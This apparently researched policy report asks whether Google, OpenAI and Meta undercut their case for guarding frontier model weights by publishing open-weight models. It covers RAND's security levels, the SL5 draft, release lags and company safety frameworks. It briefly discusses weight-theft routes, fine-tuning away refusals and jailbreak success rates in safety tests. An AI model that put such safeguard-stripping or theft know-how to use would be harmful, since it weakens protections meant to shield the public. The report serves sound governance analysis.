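# Whether developers' own open-weight releases undercut their case for costly weight security

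## What are open weights, and why do developers guard the ones they keep?

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Google, OpenAI and Meta let anyone download the weights of some models, such as Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Meta's Llama. They keep the weights of their strongest models private and treat the theft of such weights as a danger serious enough to justify costly protection. These practices seem inconsistent, because it is unclear why the theft of one model would matter so much to a company that gives another to everyone. The usual reply is that the guarded models are stronger. Whether that is enough to explain the difference depends on how much stronger they are and what the protection is for.

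### What the holder of the weights can do

Weights cost far more to make than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting weights from theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It used an estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone who obtains the weights therefore avoids nearly all of the expense. Apart from computing power, they need only the model's architecture (its structure before training), which they may be able to work out from the weights.

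Most people use AI models without ever having the weights. They reach a closed model through an app or a paid interface, and the developer runs it on machines it controls. The developer can log their requests, refuse to answer, change the model or close their accounts. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, or train it further on their own examples, but the weights stay under the developer's control. Users can run an open-weight model wherever they like, without the developer seeing what they do with it. The term "open-weight" means only that the weights are published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) avoids calling such models "open source" because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code, both of which are needed to rebuild the model from scratch.

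Publishing a model's weights lets people, for example, adapt it to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and keep sensitive data on their own computers (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). Outside researchers can also look for faults that the developer missed. But malicious users can retrain the model on harmful material, or study it for weaknesses that similar closed models share.

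Developers cannot take back weights they have released. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can go on using and sharing it. A developer who later finds a flaw can publish a better version but cannot make people switch to it. Licences offer only limited protection. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

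Theft is as permanent as publication, so developers put their effort into preventing it. RAND notes that securing particular copies of an already public model has no benefit, and it excludes such models from its study. Developers therefore don't need to explain why they leave released weights unsecured, though they may need to explain why their unreleased weights still deserve so much protection.

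### Safeguards in the weights and around them

Developers use two kinds of safeguards to try to stop misuse. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, train it to resist known tricks for getting around those refusals, or remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. System-level safeguards run outside the model, on the developer's servers. They include input and output filters, user monitoring, and bans.

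Someone who downloads or steals a model's weights gets none of the system-level safeguards. The model-level safeguards come with the weights, but most are weak against a determined person, since a modest amount of further training can undo a trained refusal. It is harder to add knowledge that the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data was ten times more effective against harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training, though filtering may also reduce the model's useful abilities.

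Releasing a model's weights therefore differs from having them stolen, even if the models are equally capable. A developer preparing a release knows that the filters and bans will be gone, and can test the model on that assumption or hold it back. The developer of a closed model may have considered it acceptable only because of those filters and bans. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could end up with people who have no reputation or legal position to protect, without any of the mitigations that accompany a deliberate release.

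How much harm either event would do also depends on what is already available. Researchers use the term marginal risk for the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) takes the idea from Kapoor and colleagues (2024). If a new open model gives no more help with a cyberattack than one people downloaded last year, its marginal risk for that purpose is close to zero, even if its answers look alarming on their own.

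Marginal risk is a simple idea but hard to measure. Two assessors can reach different answers because they started from different baselines, and a developer has to guess how people will use a model before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues also point out that each release may add only a little risk to the one before, so every step looks acceptable while the total rises substantially.

By the same reasoning, a thief gains only what the stolen model can do that public models can't. Every capable open release shrinks that gain, whoever makes it, so a developer that publishes strong models slightly reduces the value of stealing the ones it keeps. The charge that developers are inconsistent when they release some weights and argue for costly security around others rests largely on this point.

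### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well to guard weights uses a scale from the RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to reading the faint signals electronic equipment gives off, and estimated which classes of attacker could carry out each. They defined five security levels, one for each class.

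| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access controls, multifactor authentication, standard commercial products |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or opportunistic efforts | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Restricted access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of security |
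| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it, and the effort rises steeply. The first two consist mostly of good practice familiar to any careful technology company. SL4 requires giving up far more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. RAND judged that SL5 was not possible in 2024. Reaching it would probably require help from the national security community, and some of the work could take years.

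The upper levels are also less well supported, because the experts largely agreed only about SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. The scale also doesn't specify which level a given model needs, since that depends on what the model can do and who wants it.

There is little evidence about which security levels developers have reached. Lisa Thiergart, who works on a standard for SL5, estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that perhaps a few had begun on parts of SL4. She added that nobody states this publicly. Her estimate is consistent with Bengio and colleagues, who report that some companies have committed to withstanding cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which is roughly SL3, while others have made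 no public commitment on security.

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights. RAND did count one leak, arguably two, that put a leading model of its day permanently outside its developer's control, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The absence of known thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts in the RAND study said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

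### What high security costs

The most detailed account of the top security level comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on security staff from the AI companies. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft aims to make this level of protection achievable by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on measures that a company must plan years ahead, such as shielded buildings.

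A developer would first secure its hardware by doing its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, it would keep the weights in smaller enclosures, each in a single building and with too little outgoing bandwidth to send out the full file. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these restrictions may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They also find that current AI chips are not ready. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, lacks features that they expect to take years to develop.

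Research also slows down, because no code could run near the weights until somebody had tested and signed it, and researchers try out new code all day. The RAND experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others called a cut that deep unnecessary or unworkable.

The draft standard also covers staff, sorting employees into five grades of sensitivity. For the highest grades, it requires interviews with the employee and their referees, close monitoring at work, and restrictions that continue after the person leaves. It also requires two people to approve critical operations on the weights. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help.

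Weights are among the easier secrets to keep, even though protecting them takes heavy security. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare them with research know-how, which sits in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. A company can gather its weights in a few places and guard those.

No developer appears to publish what it spends on weight security. The closest evidence of the cost comes from Anthropic, which is not one of the three companies at issue here. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the company disclosed in its share prospectus that it had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, to strengthen its defences against weight theft. It also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress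 against competitors and affect its revenue.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller account of the delay on 30 November 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, put the delay at six weeks or more and quoted two reasons for it, weight security and the quality of the model's alignment. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (2026) reported that more than 100 technical staff moved from building models to safety work and that some product launches slipped. Six weeks matters in a field that moves this fast. But because there were two reasons for the delay, it is impossible to say how much of it was due to security, and one company's delay is a poor guide to how much security slows Google, OpenAI or Meta.

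### Three reasons to pay for it

People who defend this expense have three different things in mind, and a company's own open releases bear on each of them differently.

One reason developers guard weights is to prevent misuse, since a criminal or terrorist group could get a powerful model and strip out its refusals. The right measure here is marginal risk. If a company's open model already gives such people the same dangerous help as its closed one, securing the closed one does little for public safety. But the open release doesn't weaken the case for security if only the closed model has the dangerous ability.

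Another reason to guard weights is to keep a national lead. The thief would be a rival state, which gains by improving its position relative to the leader. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research, whose models could help build better models quickly. A state that stole one might catch up in a race where a few months matter. Public weights also help the rival, but they help everyone else too, and they bring it level with the leader only if the leader has published its best model. On this view, a fairly small gap between the open and the closed model might justify a great deal of protection.

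The last reason is to protect a commercial asset. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a competitor with the weights could offer the same service without that expense. This reason is the easiest to reconcile with open releases, since companies in many industries give away an older or smaller product and charge for the best one. A company can decide for itself how much protection its investment is worth buying. But the case for government help with vetting and intelligence, or for making high security compulsory, has to rest on misuse or the national lead.

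## What have Google, OpenAI and Meta released, and how far behind was it?

Developers' open-weight models have lagged behind their closed models by anywhere from zero to about a year. This release lag is the time between a developer having a capability in a closed model and publishing weights with equal capability. Developers seldom disclose when they finished a closed model, so the estimates in the table start from its public launch and are a little too short. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights, and models with more of them are usually more capable.

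| Developer | Open release | Date | Parameters | Licence | Best closed model at the time | Estimated release lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Up to 405 billion | Custom | None stronger | None |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | 109 and 400 billion | Custom | None stronger | None |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 | o3 | About four months |
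| OpenAI | gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 21 billion | Apache 2.0 | o3 | About six months |
| xAI | Grok 2.5 | August 2025 | About 270 billion | Custom | Grok 4 | Up to a year |
| Google | Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Up to 31 billion | Apache 2.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About a year |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | Custom | Muse Wonder | Two to three months |

Anthropic isn't in the table because it has never published the weights of a Claude model, so it has no open-weight releases that could undercut its case for weight security.

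### The record, company by company

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) described the larger one as nearly equal to o4-mini on reasoning tests and the smaller one as similar to o3-mini. OpenAI had launched those closed models in April and January 2025, so the lags were four and six months. But o4-mini and o3-mini were small, cheap models. The best closed model OpenAI offered when it released gpt-oss was o3, and GPT-5 followed two days later.

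OpenAI has added little to its open-weight releases since. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced versions of the two gpt-oss models fine-tuned to check text against a safety policy. Lambert's October 2026 lecture, *Open Language Models*, includes a timeline of important open models, and gpt-oss is the only OpenAI entry. Every release OpenAI listed on its website from late September to early November 2026 was a closed model or product. OpenAI's closed models had meanwhile moved on to GPT-6 Astra. Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported its launch in September.

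The four-month lag therefore applies only to a single day in August 2025. OpenAI then had GPT-5's abilities in a closed model for at least fifteen months without, it appears, publishing weights that matched them, so the lag for those abilities was still growing.

Google adds to its open line more often. It published Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 in four sizes, the smallest of which run on phones. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) announced a laptop-sized version in June. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) reported the early December release of CellGemma, a specialised offshoot of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs. In late November, the documentation in Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* still presented Gemma 4 as the current generation, while Google's closed line had already reached Gemini 4.

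Meta published the weights of its main Llama models from 2023 until April 2025. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, which people could use only through Meta's own products and a private interface. The technology news site The Decoder, in *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, reported that Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from several benchmarks. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier. Meta had gone from no gap between its open and closed models to a gap of 34 points.

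Meta began to close that gap in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model for agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps). Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. Lambert argued in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026) that it was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training to make up for the missing system-level safeguards. Muse Spark Open scored one point lower than 1.2 on the Intelligence Index. Lambert's main evidence was a remark by Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, that the company was preparing to publish 1.2. Another small clue is that the picture file in Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), has "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights" in its name.

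If Lambert is right, the lag was short. Meta launched the previous version, 1.1, on 9 July, according to Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*. Version 1.2 came later, so Meta had offered it for less than fourteen weeks when it published the weights. Wang made his remark when Muse Glimmer came out in August, so two to three months is a fair estimate. By October, however, Meta had Muse Spark 1.3, and a few days before the open release it had launched Muse Wonder, a closed model that Lambert placed roughly level with GPT-6 Astra.

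Elon Musk's company xAI has published older models after replacing them. It released the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024, about four months after its debut, and those of Grok 2.5 in August 2025. Musk described Grok 2.5 as xAI's best model of 2024. By August 2026 the company's flagship was the closed Grok 4.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

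The releases differ more in their licences than in how far behind they were. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell a model. Google adopted it only with Gemma 4, and according to Lambert's lecture, the terms of earlier Gemma models allowed Google to restrict their use remotely. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open is stricter. It includes an acceptable-use policy and requires products to display the words "Built with Muse". Companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate agreement with Meta. Lambert expected many users to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant breaches.

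### How to estimate a lag

Gemma 4 is a good example because Google has tested its open and closed models on some of the same benchmarks. The lag is the number of months between the open model's launch and the launch of the same developer's first closed model to reach about the same score.

The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) gives the largest Gemma 4 model a score of 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Google reported 84.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it launched that model in late March 2025. Gemma 4 came out at the start of April 2026, so the lag is about twelve months. The lag is the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of expert questions across many subjects, where Gemma 4 scored 19.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18.8%. These comparisons are approximate because Google ran the tests a year apart and may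 have used different settings.

A benchmark that relies on people's preferences makes Gemma 4 look much closer to the frontier. On Arena, people see two anonymous answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the site turns their votes into ratings like those of chess players. In June 2026 the largest Gemma 4 model had a rating of 1451, while the top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 1508. When two models are *d* points apart, the expected share of wins for the weaker one is

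1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A 57-point difference means that people would prefer the answer from a model that fits on a desktop computer in about 42% of comparisons with the best closed model.

Arena makes the gap look almost trivial because it compresses differences that show up on other tests. The two largest Gemma 4 models are only 13 points apart there, so the weaker one should win 48% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, the stronger model scores 19.5% and the weaker 8.7%. On Terminal Bench Hard, which tests multi-step work at a computer's command line, they score 36% and 14%. Most people who vote on Arena presumably don't ask for anything that would expose the difference. Gemma 4 is also far behind the closed frontier on the harder tests. In the month Gemma 4 launched, the closed model Muse Spark scored 50.2% on Humanity's Last Exam in its extended thinking mode.

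The lag for gpt-oss also depends on the test. OpenAI found that the larger model matched or beat o4-mini in competition coding, mathematics and health questions. But The Decoder reported that it was more prone to factual errors, so the lag on a test of factual recall would be longer than four months.

For weight security, performance on difficult multi-step tasks is a better guide than performance in everyday chat. Someone who steals a model to attack computer networks, or a state that steals one to speed up its AI research, needs a model that can keep working on a hard problem. Arena therefore makes open models look like closer substitutes for the guarded ones than they are. Even the harder public benchmarks are an imperfect guide, because few measure dangerous abilities directly.

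### Old flagships, small models and flagships at launch

A short lag can result from quite different practices, and they don't all have the same bearing on security.

Some developers publish a former flagship once they have something better. xAI did this with Grok 2.5, and Meta did nearly the same with Muse Spark Open. The developer gives away weights that it was guarding not long before, so its security only delayed other people's access to them. A thief who took Muse Spark 1.2 on its launch day would have had it two or three months before everyone else. If Meta had been certain from the start that it would publish, it would have had little reason to pay for more than modest protection. But a developer may not be certain, because it may still find a danger that rules out publication, and withholding the weights would then keep them from others only if nobody had already stolen them.

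OpenAI and Google build smaller models for release. Their flagships stay closed even when they are old, so a thief who took one would have something the public never gets. Building separate models for release can also protect trade secrets. In *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, Goldman (2025) reported that Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that OpenAI had deliberately built gpt-oss from publicly known architectural components so that it could release a useful model without showing competitors how its best ones work.

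A model built for release also has to fit on the user's hardware, which limits how capable it can be. The larger gpt-oss runs on a single high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the largest Gemma 4 model takes up about 19 gigabytes when compressed. Google DeepMind's *Gemma* describes the family as "lightweight". Small models keep improving, however, so a developer that never publishes anything above a certain size will still publish more capable models each year. The Gemma Team found that its smallest Gemma 4 model roughly matched the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 with about a tenth of the parameters, though part of the gain may come from a new mode that lets the model reason at length before answering.

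Meta's Llama 3.1 is the clearest case of a developer publishing its flagship model at launch. Meta offered no stronger closed model in July 2024, so after the release it had no better weights to protect. Security could matter only before the launch, when Meta could still decide not to release the weights. A company that followed this practice would find it hard to justify costly long-term protection of its best weights. None of the three companies does so now, since Meta stopped when it launched Muse Spark.

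A lag in months on a named benchmark is more informative than the common summary that all these open models are "one generation behind", because a generation is whatever the developer chooses to give a new name. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, the larger model was about as good as a small model of the current generation. Two days later it was a generation behind GPT-5, and after September 2026 it was two behind GPT-6, although the model had not changed. Google's launch announcement, *Gemma 4*, traces the model to the same research as Gemini 3, then the current generation, but the model's scores on the two question sets match those of the previous generation. Muse Spark Open probably trails Muse Spark 1.3 by one minor version, but it also trails Muse Wonder, which belongs to a separate and stronger line.

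### Why the developers publish

The developers' stated reasons for releasing open weights are mostly about customers. Before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said that startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the open models complementary to the company's other products. In the launch announcement, OpenAI directed customers who needed image input or built-in tools to its paid models.

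Google has a similar commercial interest. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), a post on its open-source blog, called open technology good for the company, its users and the world. According to *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026), Gemma 4 is the foundation for Gemini Nano 4, the next version of the model that Google puts on Android phones, and apps written for one will work with the other. Publishing Gemma therefore gives Google a more concrete benefit, because developers write software for its phones before the new model reaches them. Google counted 400 million Gemma downloads at the launch in April 2026, and *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) announced in August that the total had passed one billion.

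Meta says it releases weights so that people are free to run advanced models at home, and it advertised that Muse Spark Open runs on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. But it has a commercial interest too, since the licence requires large companies to negotiate with Meta. Money may also explain why Meta stopped publishing its best models. The Decoder suggested that the company's enormous spending on data centres and staff eventually had to pay for itself.

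All three companies also point to benefits for research. OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the reasoning that gpt-oss writes before it answers, so that outsiders could study whether such reasoning reveals misbehaviour. It also offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in the models. Google cites work with Yale University on new approaches to cancer therapy. Meta says open releases help advance safety work across the field.

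Competition with China is the other main reason. After the success of open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. When gpt-oss came out, he welcomed the prospect of the world building on an open American system with democratic values. Goldman saw the release as a strategic response to Chinese competition and noted that OpenAI had declined to compare gpt-oss with Chinese models. Meta made nationality its headline claim for Muse Spark Open.

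That claim doesn't rule out stronger Chinese models, and there were some. Lambert placed Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which Chinese companies had released in July and August. Without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Gemma 4 also ranked below several Chinese models on Arena in June. A short release lag therefore doesn't mean that a developer has made new abilities available. Across all developers, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average gap between the best open and the best closed models at about four months, far less than Google's one-year lag.

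These reasons call for different levels of capability in an open model. A small model is enough to let a hospital keep its data in-house, prepare app developers for the next phone, or support much research. A company that wants the world to build on American models has to offer something close to the steadily improving models that Chinese companies give away. Meta's release in October was far larger than gpt-oss or Gemma 4, and it followed its closed version much sooner than Gemma 4 did. If OpenAI and Google are as serious as Meta about getting the world to build on American models, their open models will have to move closer to the ones they guard.

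## Do the developers' own rules allow both practices at once?

On paper, they do. OpenAI, Google and Meta have each written a safety framework, a document that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions a model needs once it has them. The level of ability that triggers the precautions is the capability threshold. The companies' defence of releasing some weights while guarding others amounts to an argument in four steps:

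1. A developer should secure a model's weights in proportion to how dangerous the model is.
2. The model it releases is below the capability threshold.
3. The model it guards is at or above the threshold.
4. So a single rule permits the release and requires the guarding.

The conclusion follows from the first three steps, so a critic has to dispute one of them. Step 2 is false if the released model is above the threshold, and step 3 is false if the guarded model is below it. Step 1 is open to challenge if the required precautions shrink whenever somebody else publishes a stronger model, because security would then depend on what is already public as well as on how dangerous the model is.

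### What the rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. In AI research, a High model would help OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

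A High rating in any area brings the same security requirements, which apply during development. OpenAI must limit access to people who need it for their jobs, require multifactor authentication, encrypt its data and build overlapping layers of defence. Staff must watch for intrusions around the clock, and outside auditors must check the controls regularly. OpenAI links these requirements to general corporate security standards and doesn't assign them a RAND level. They mostly resemble SL2, with some measures against insider threats, and fall far short of SL5's isolated networks.

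OpenAI had no security standard for Critical models when it wrote the framework, and it committed to halting development of any such model until it had one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new version, noted that the company had yet to work out this important part.

That became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI found that its forthcoming model Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, though some Astra training continued under the new controls. The company promised to revise the framework.

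OpenAI reported great cost and delay from these measures. It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. But the new controls mostly restrict what a model can reach, such as the internet and other internal networks, and OpenAI would need many of them even if nobody wanted to steal the weights.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) is the only one of the three that ties its thresholds to RAND's scale. It recommends a minimum security level for each threshold.

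| What the model can do | Recommended security | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal well-guarded weights |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe harm | SL2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can adapt, and higher security would slow innovation |
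| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | SL2+ | The harm is slower, and society can defend itself in other ways |
| Speed up AI progress substantially | SL3 | A thief could move on to stronger models, though the weights are only part of what produces the speed-up |
| Do the work of any AI research team at Google for about the same cost | SL4 | A thief could soon have far more powerful models |

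SL2+ is Google DeepMind's own addition to the scale. It builds on SL2 with protections against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and a team that looks for insider threats. The company adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its detailed list of measures, and says its actual security may often exceed the recommendations.

These recommendations are lower than the public debate about weight security might suggest. Google DeepMind recommends only SL2+ even for a model that could greatly help with a biological attack. It recommends SL4, the level at which security starts to slow work a lot, only for a model that can automate AI research, and it doesn't recommend SL5 for any model. Its case for SL4 therefore depends on the fear that a thief could use the model to build better AI. That fear is closer to the worry about a national lead than to the worry about misuse.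 An open Gemma model would weaken the case only if it gave the public much of the same ability to automate research.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its rules, dates from April 2026 and covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. Meta describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen in each area and rates a model by how much it could contribute to any of them.

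| Rating | When it applies | Security for the weights | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Heightened access controls, as far as they are technically feasible and commercially practicable | Continue development only if catastrophic risks are acceptable; deploy only after reducing the risk to moderate or lower |
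| High | Deployment could contribute substantially to a catastrophe | Heightened access controls and protection against theft and tampering | Deploy only after reducing the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but couldn't contribute substantially | Depends on the deployment strategy | Deploy |

Oddly, only the critical rating comes with an exception for what is commercially practicable. Meta doesn't define "heightened" or name the attackers it wants to stop, so these requirements could mean anything from SL2 to SL4. The bottom row matters most for open releases. If Meta rates two models moderate, it can publish one and secure the weights of the other. The difference in security then comes entirely from Meta's plans for the models, not from how dangerous they are, so the four-step argument can't explain it.

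By October 2026 Meta was citing a newer document, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. When it released Muse Spark Open, Meta announced that the model had met this framework's thresholds for release. In the announcement, Meta didn't give the thresholds or say whether the new framework had replaced the April version. The April rules are still useful for judging the closed Muse Spark, which Meta launched under them, but they may not have governed the open release.

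Anthropic is a useful comparison because it guards its models and publishes none of them. Its policy has much in common with those of the other three companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists all four among the companies that set conditions for halting development. OpenAI has acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. But Anthropic needs only steps 1 and 3 to justify its security, since it never has to show that a model is safe to publish. If it wrongly rates a model as harmless, it can still tighten security later, provided nobody has stolen the weights by then, whereas the other three can't take back weights they published by the same mistake.

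### If the guarded model is below the threshold too

In this case the safety rules don't require the developer to guard the weights, so it must have some other reason for doing so. OpenAI was in this position in April 2025, when it published a framework stating that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, couldn't yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It had released no language-model weights since GPT-2, so it was guarding a whole range of models that, by its own account, were not dangerous enough to need it. A company may protect its weights as a commercial asset, but the four-step argument doesn't cover that.

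But by June 2025 OpenAI's best models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and OpenAI outlined extra safeguards and security controls in response. Fourteen months later it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Step 3 is now easy to defend for OpenAI's strongest models, though not for all its older ones. OpenAI launched o3-mini in January 2025, before it declared its models incapable of posing severe risks. It later published the weights of gpt-oss-20b, which performs about as well as o3-mini. It still keeps o3-mini's weights private, though the thresholds give no reason to do so.

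Developers also guard models when they are unsure how dangerous they are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal duties, describes treating some models as over a threshold because OpenAI couldn't rule it out. This is sensible, but it sets a demanding standard for open releases, because a developer that follows it should publish a model only if it can show that the model falls below the threshold.

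A moderate rating under Meta's rules may also understate how much security a closed model needs. Meta commits to measuring what a model can do after specialised further training only if it might publish the weights or let customers fine-tune them. For other models, such training is optional. A thief could do that training however Meta planned to deploy the model, so a closed model might be rated moderate even though a thief could make it more dangerous than the rating implies. Meta partly addresses this for chemical and biological weapons by counting weight theft among the scenarios that can make a model critical, but its cyber tests include no comparable provision.

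### If the released model is above it

The companies differ most over whether they could knowingly publish a dangerous model. Google DeepMind explicitly leaves this open. A model that reaches a threshold normally needs the recommended security, but the company can waive this if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It doesn't explain how it would compare the two.

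Such a clause is reasonable, because a model that helps attackers find software flaws also helps defenders, and defenders who can't send their code to an outside company may need to run the model themselves. But a release under this clause would not fit the four-step argument. Google would be publishing a model for its usefulness despite considering it dangerous, and would then have to explain why weighing usefulness against danger didn't also favour releasing Gemini's weights.

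In the first version of Meta's framework, from February 2025, the instruction for a high-risk model was "Do not release". In April 2026 Meta changed this to "Deploy with mitigations" and replaced "Stop" with "Develop with mitigations" for critical models. The new version is stricter in one respect, because a model no longer has to "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to count as critical. It is now enough that developing the model further could contribute substantially to one. More models could therefore be rated critical, but neither a high nor a critical rating now rules out release.

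Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which introduced the new rules, described them as covering open, limited-access and closed models. Before publishing the weights of a high-risk model, Meta would have to reduce the risk to moderate or lower and assume that attackers could retrain the model.

How hard this would be depends on what Meta accepts as proof. One of its examples uses BioTIER, a test that includes requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. Meta would want the model to refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use known tricks to get around its refusals. A model could therefore pass while answering up to 60% of requests unsafely when testers use those tricks. Meta calls the figures illustrative and may raise them for riskier deployments, which an open release presumably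 is. Even so, they are low for weights that the company could never recall.

No clause in OpenAI's rules forbids publishing a High model, but other requirements make it very difficult. OpenAI accepts three kinds of evidence that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a model: the model reliably withholds dangerous help, monitoring catches abuse in time, or only trustworthy people have access. Publishing the weights rules out the last two. OpenAI would have to show that the model withholds dangerous help even after retraining, using a protection such as keeping hazardous material out of the training data. It would also have to reconcile publication with its rule that access to High models be strictly limited.

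### If the requirements fall when others release

If a Chinese company publishes a model as good at cyberattacks as one OpenAI is guarding, OpenAI's model is still as dangerous as before but less worth stealing. A developer could respond by raising the threshold at which precautions apply, or by keeping the threshold and requiring weaker precautions.

The thresholds are mostly fixed. OpenAI judges a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures the added harm from misuse against a world without generative AI.

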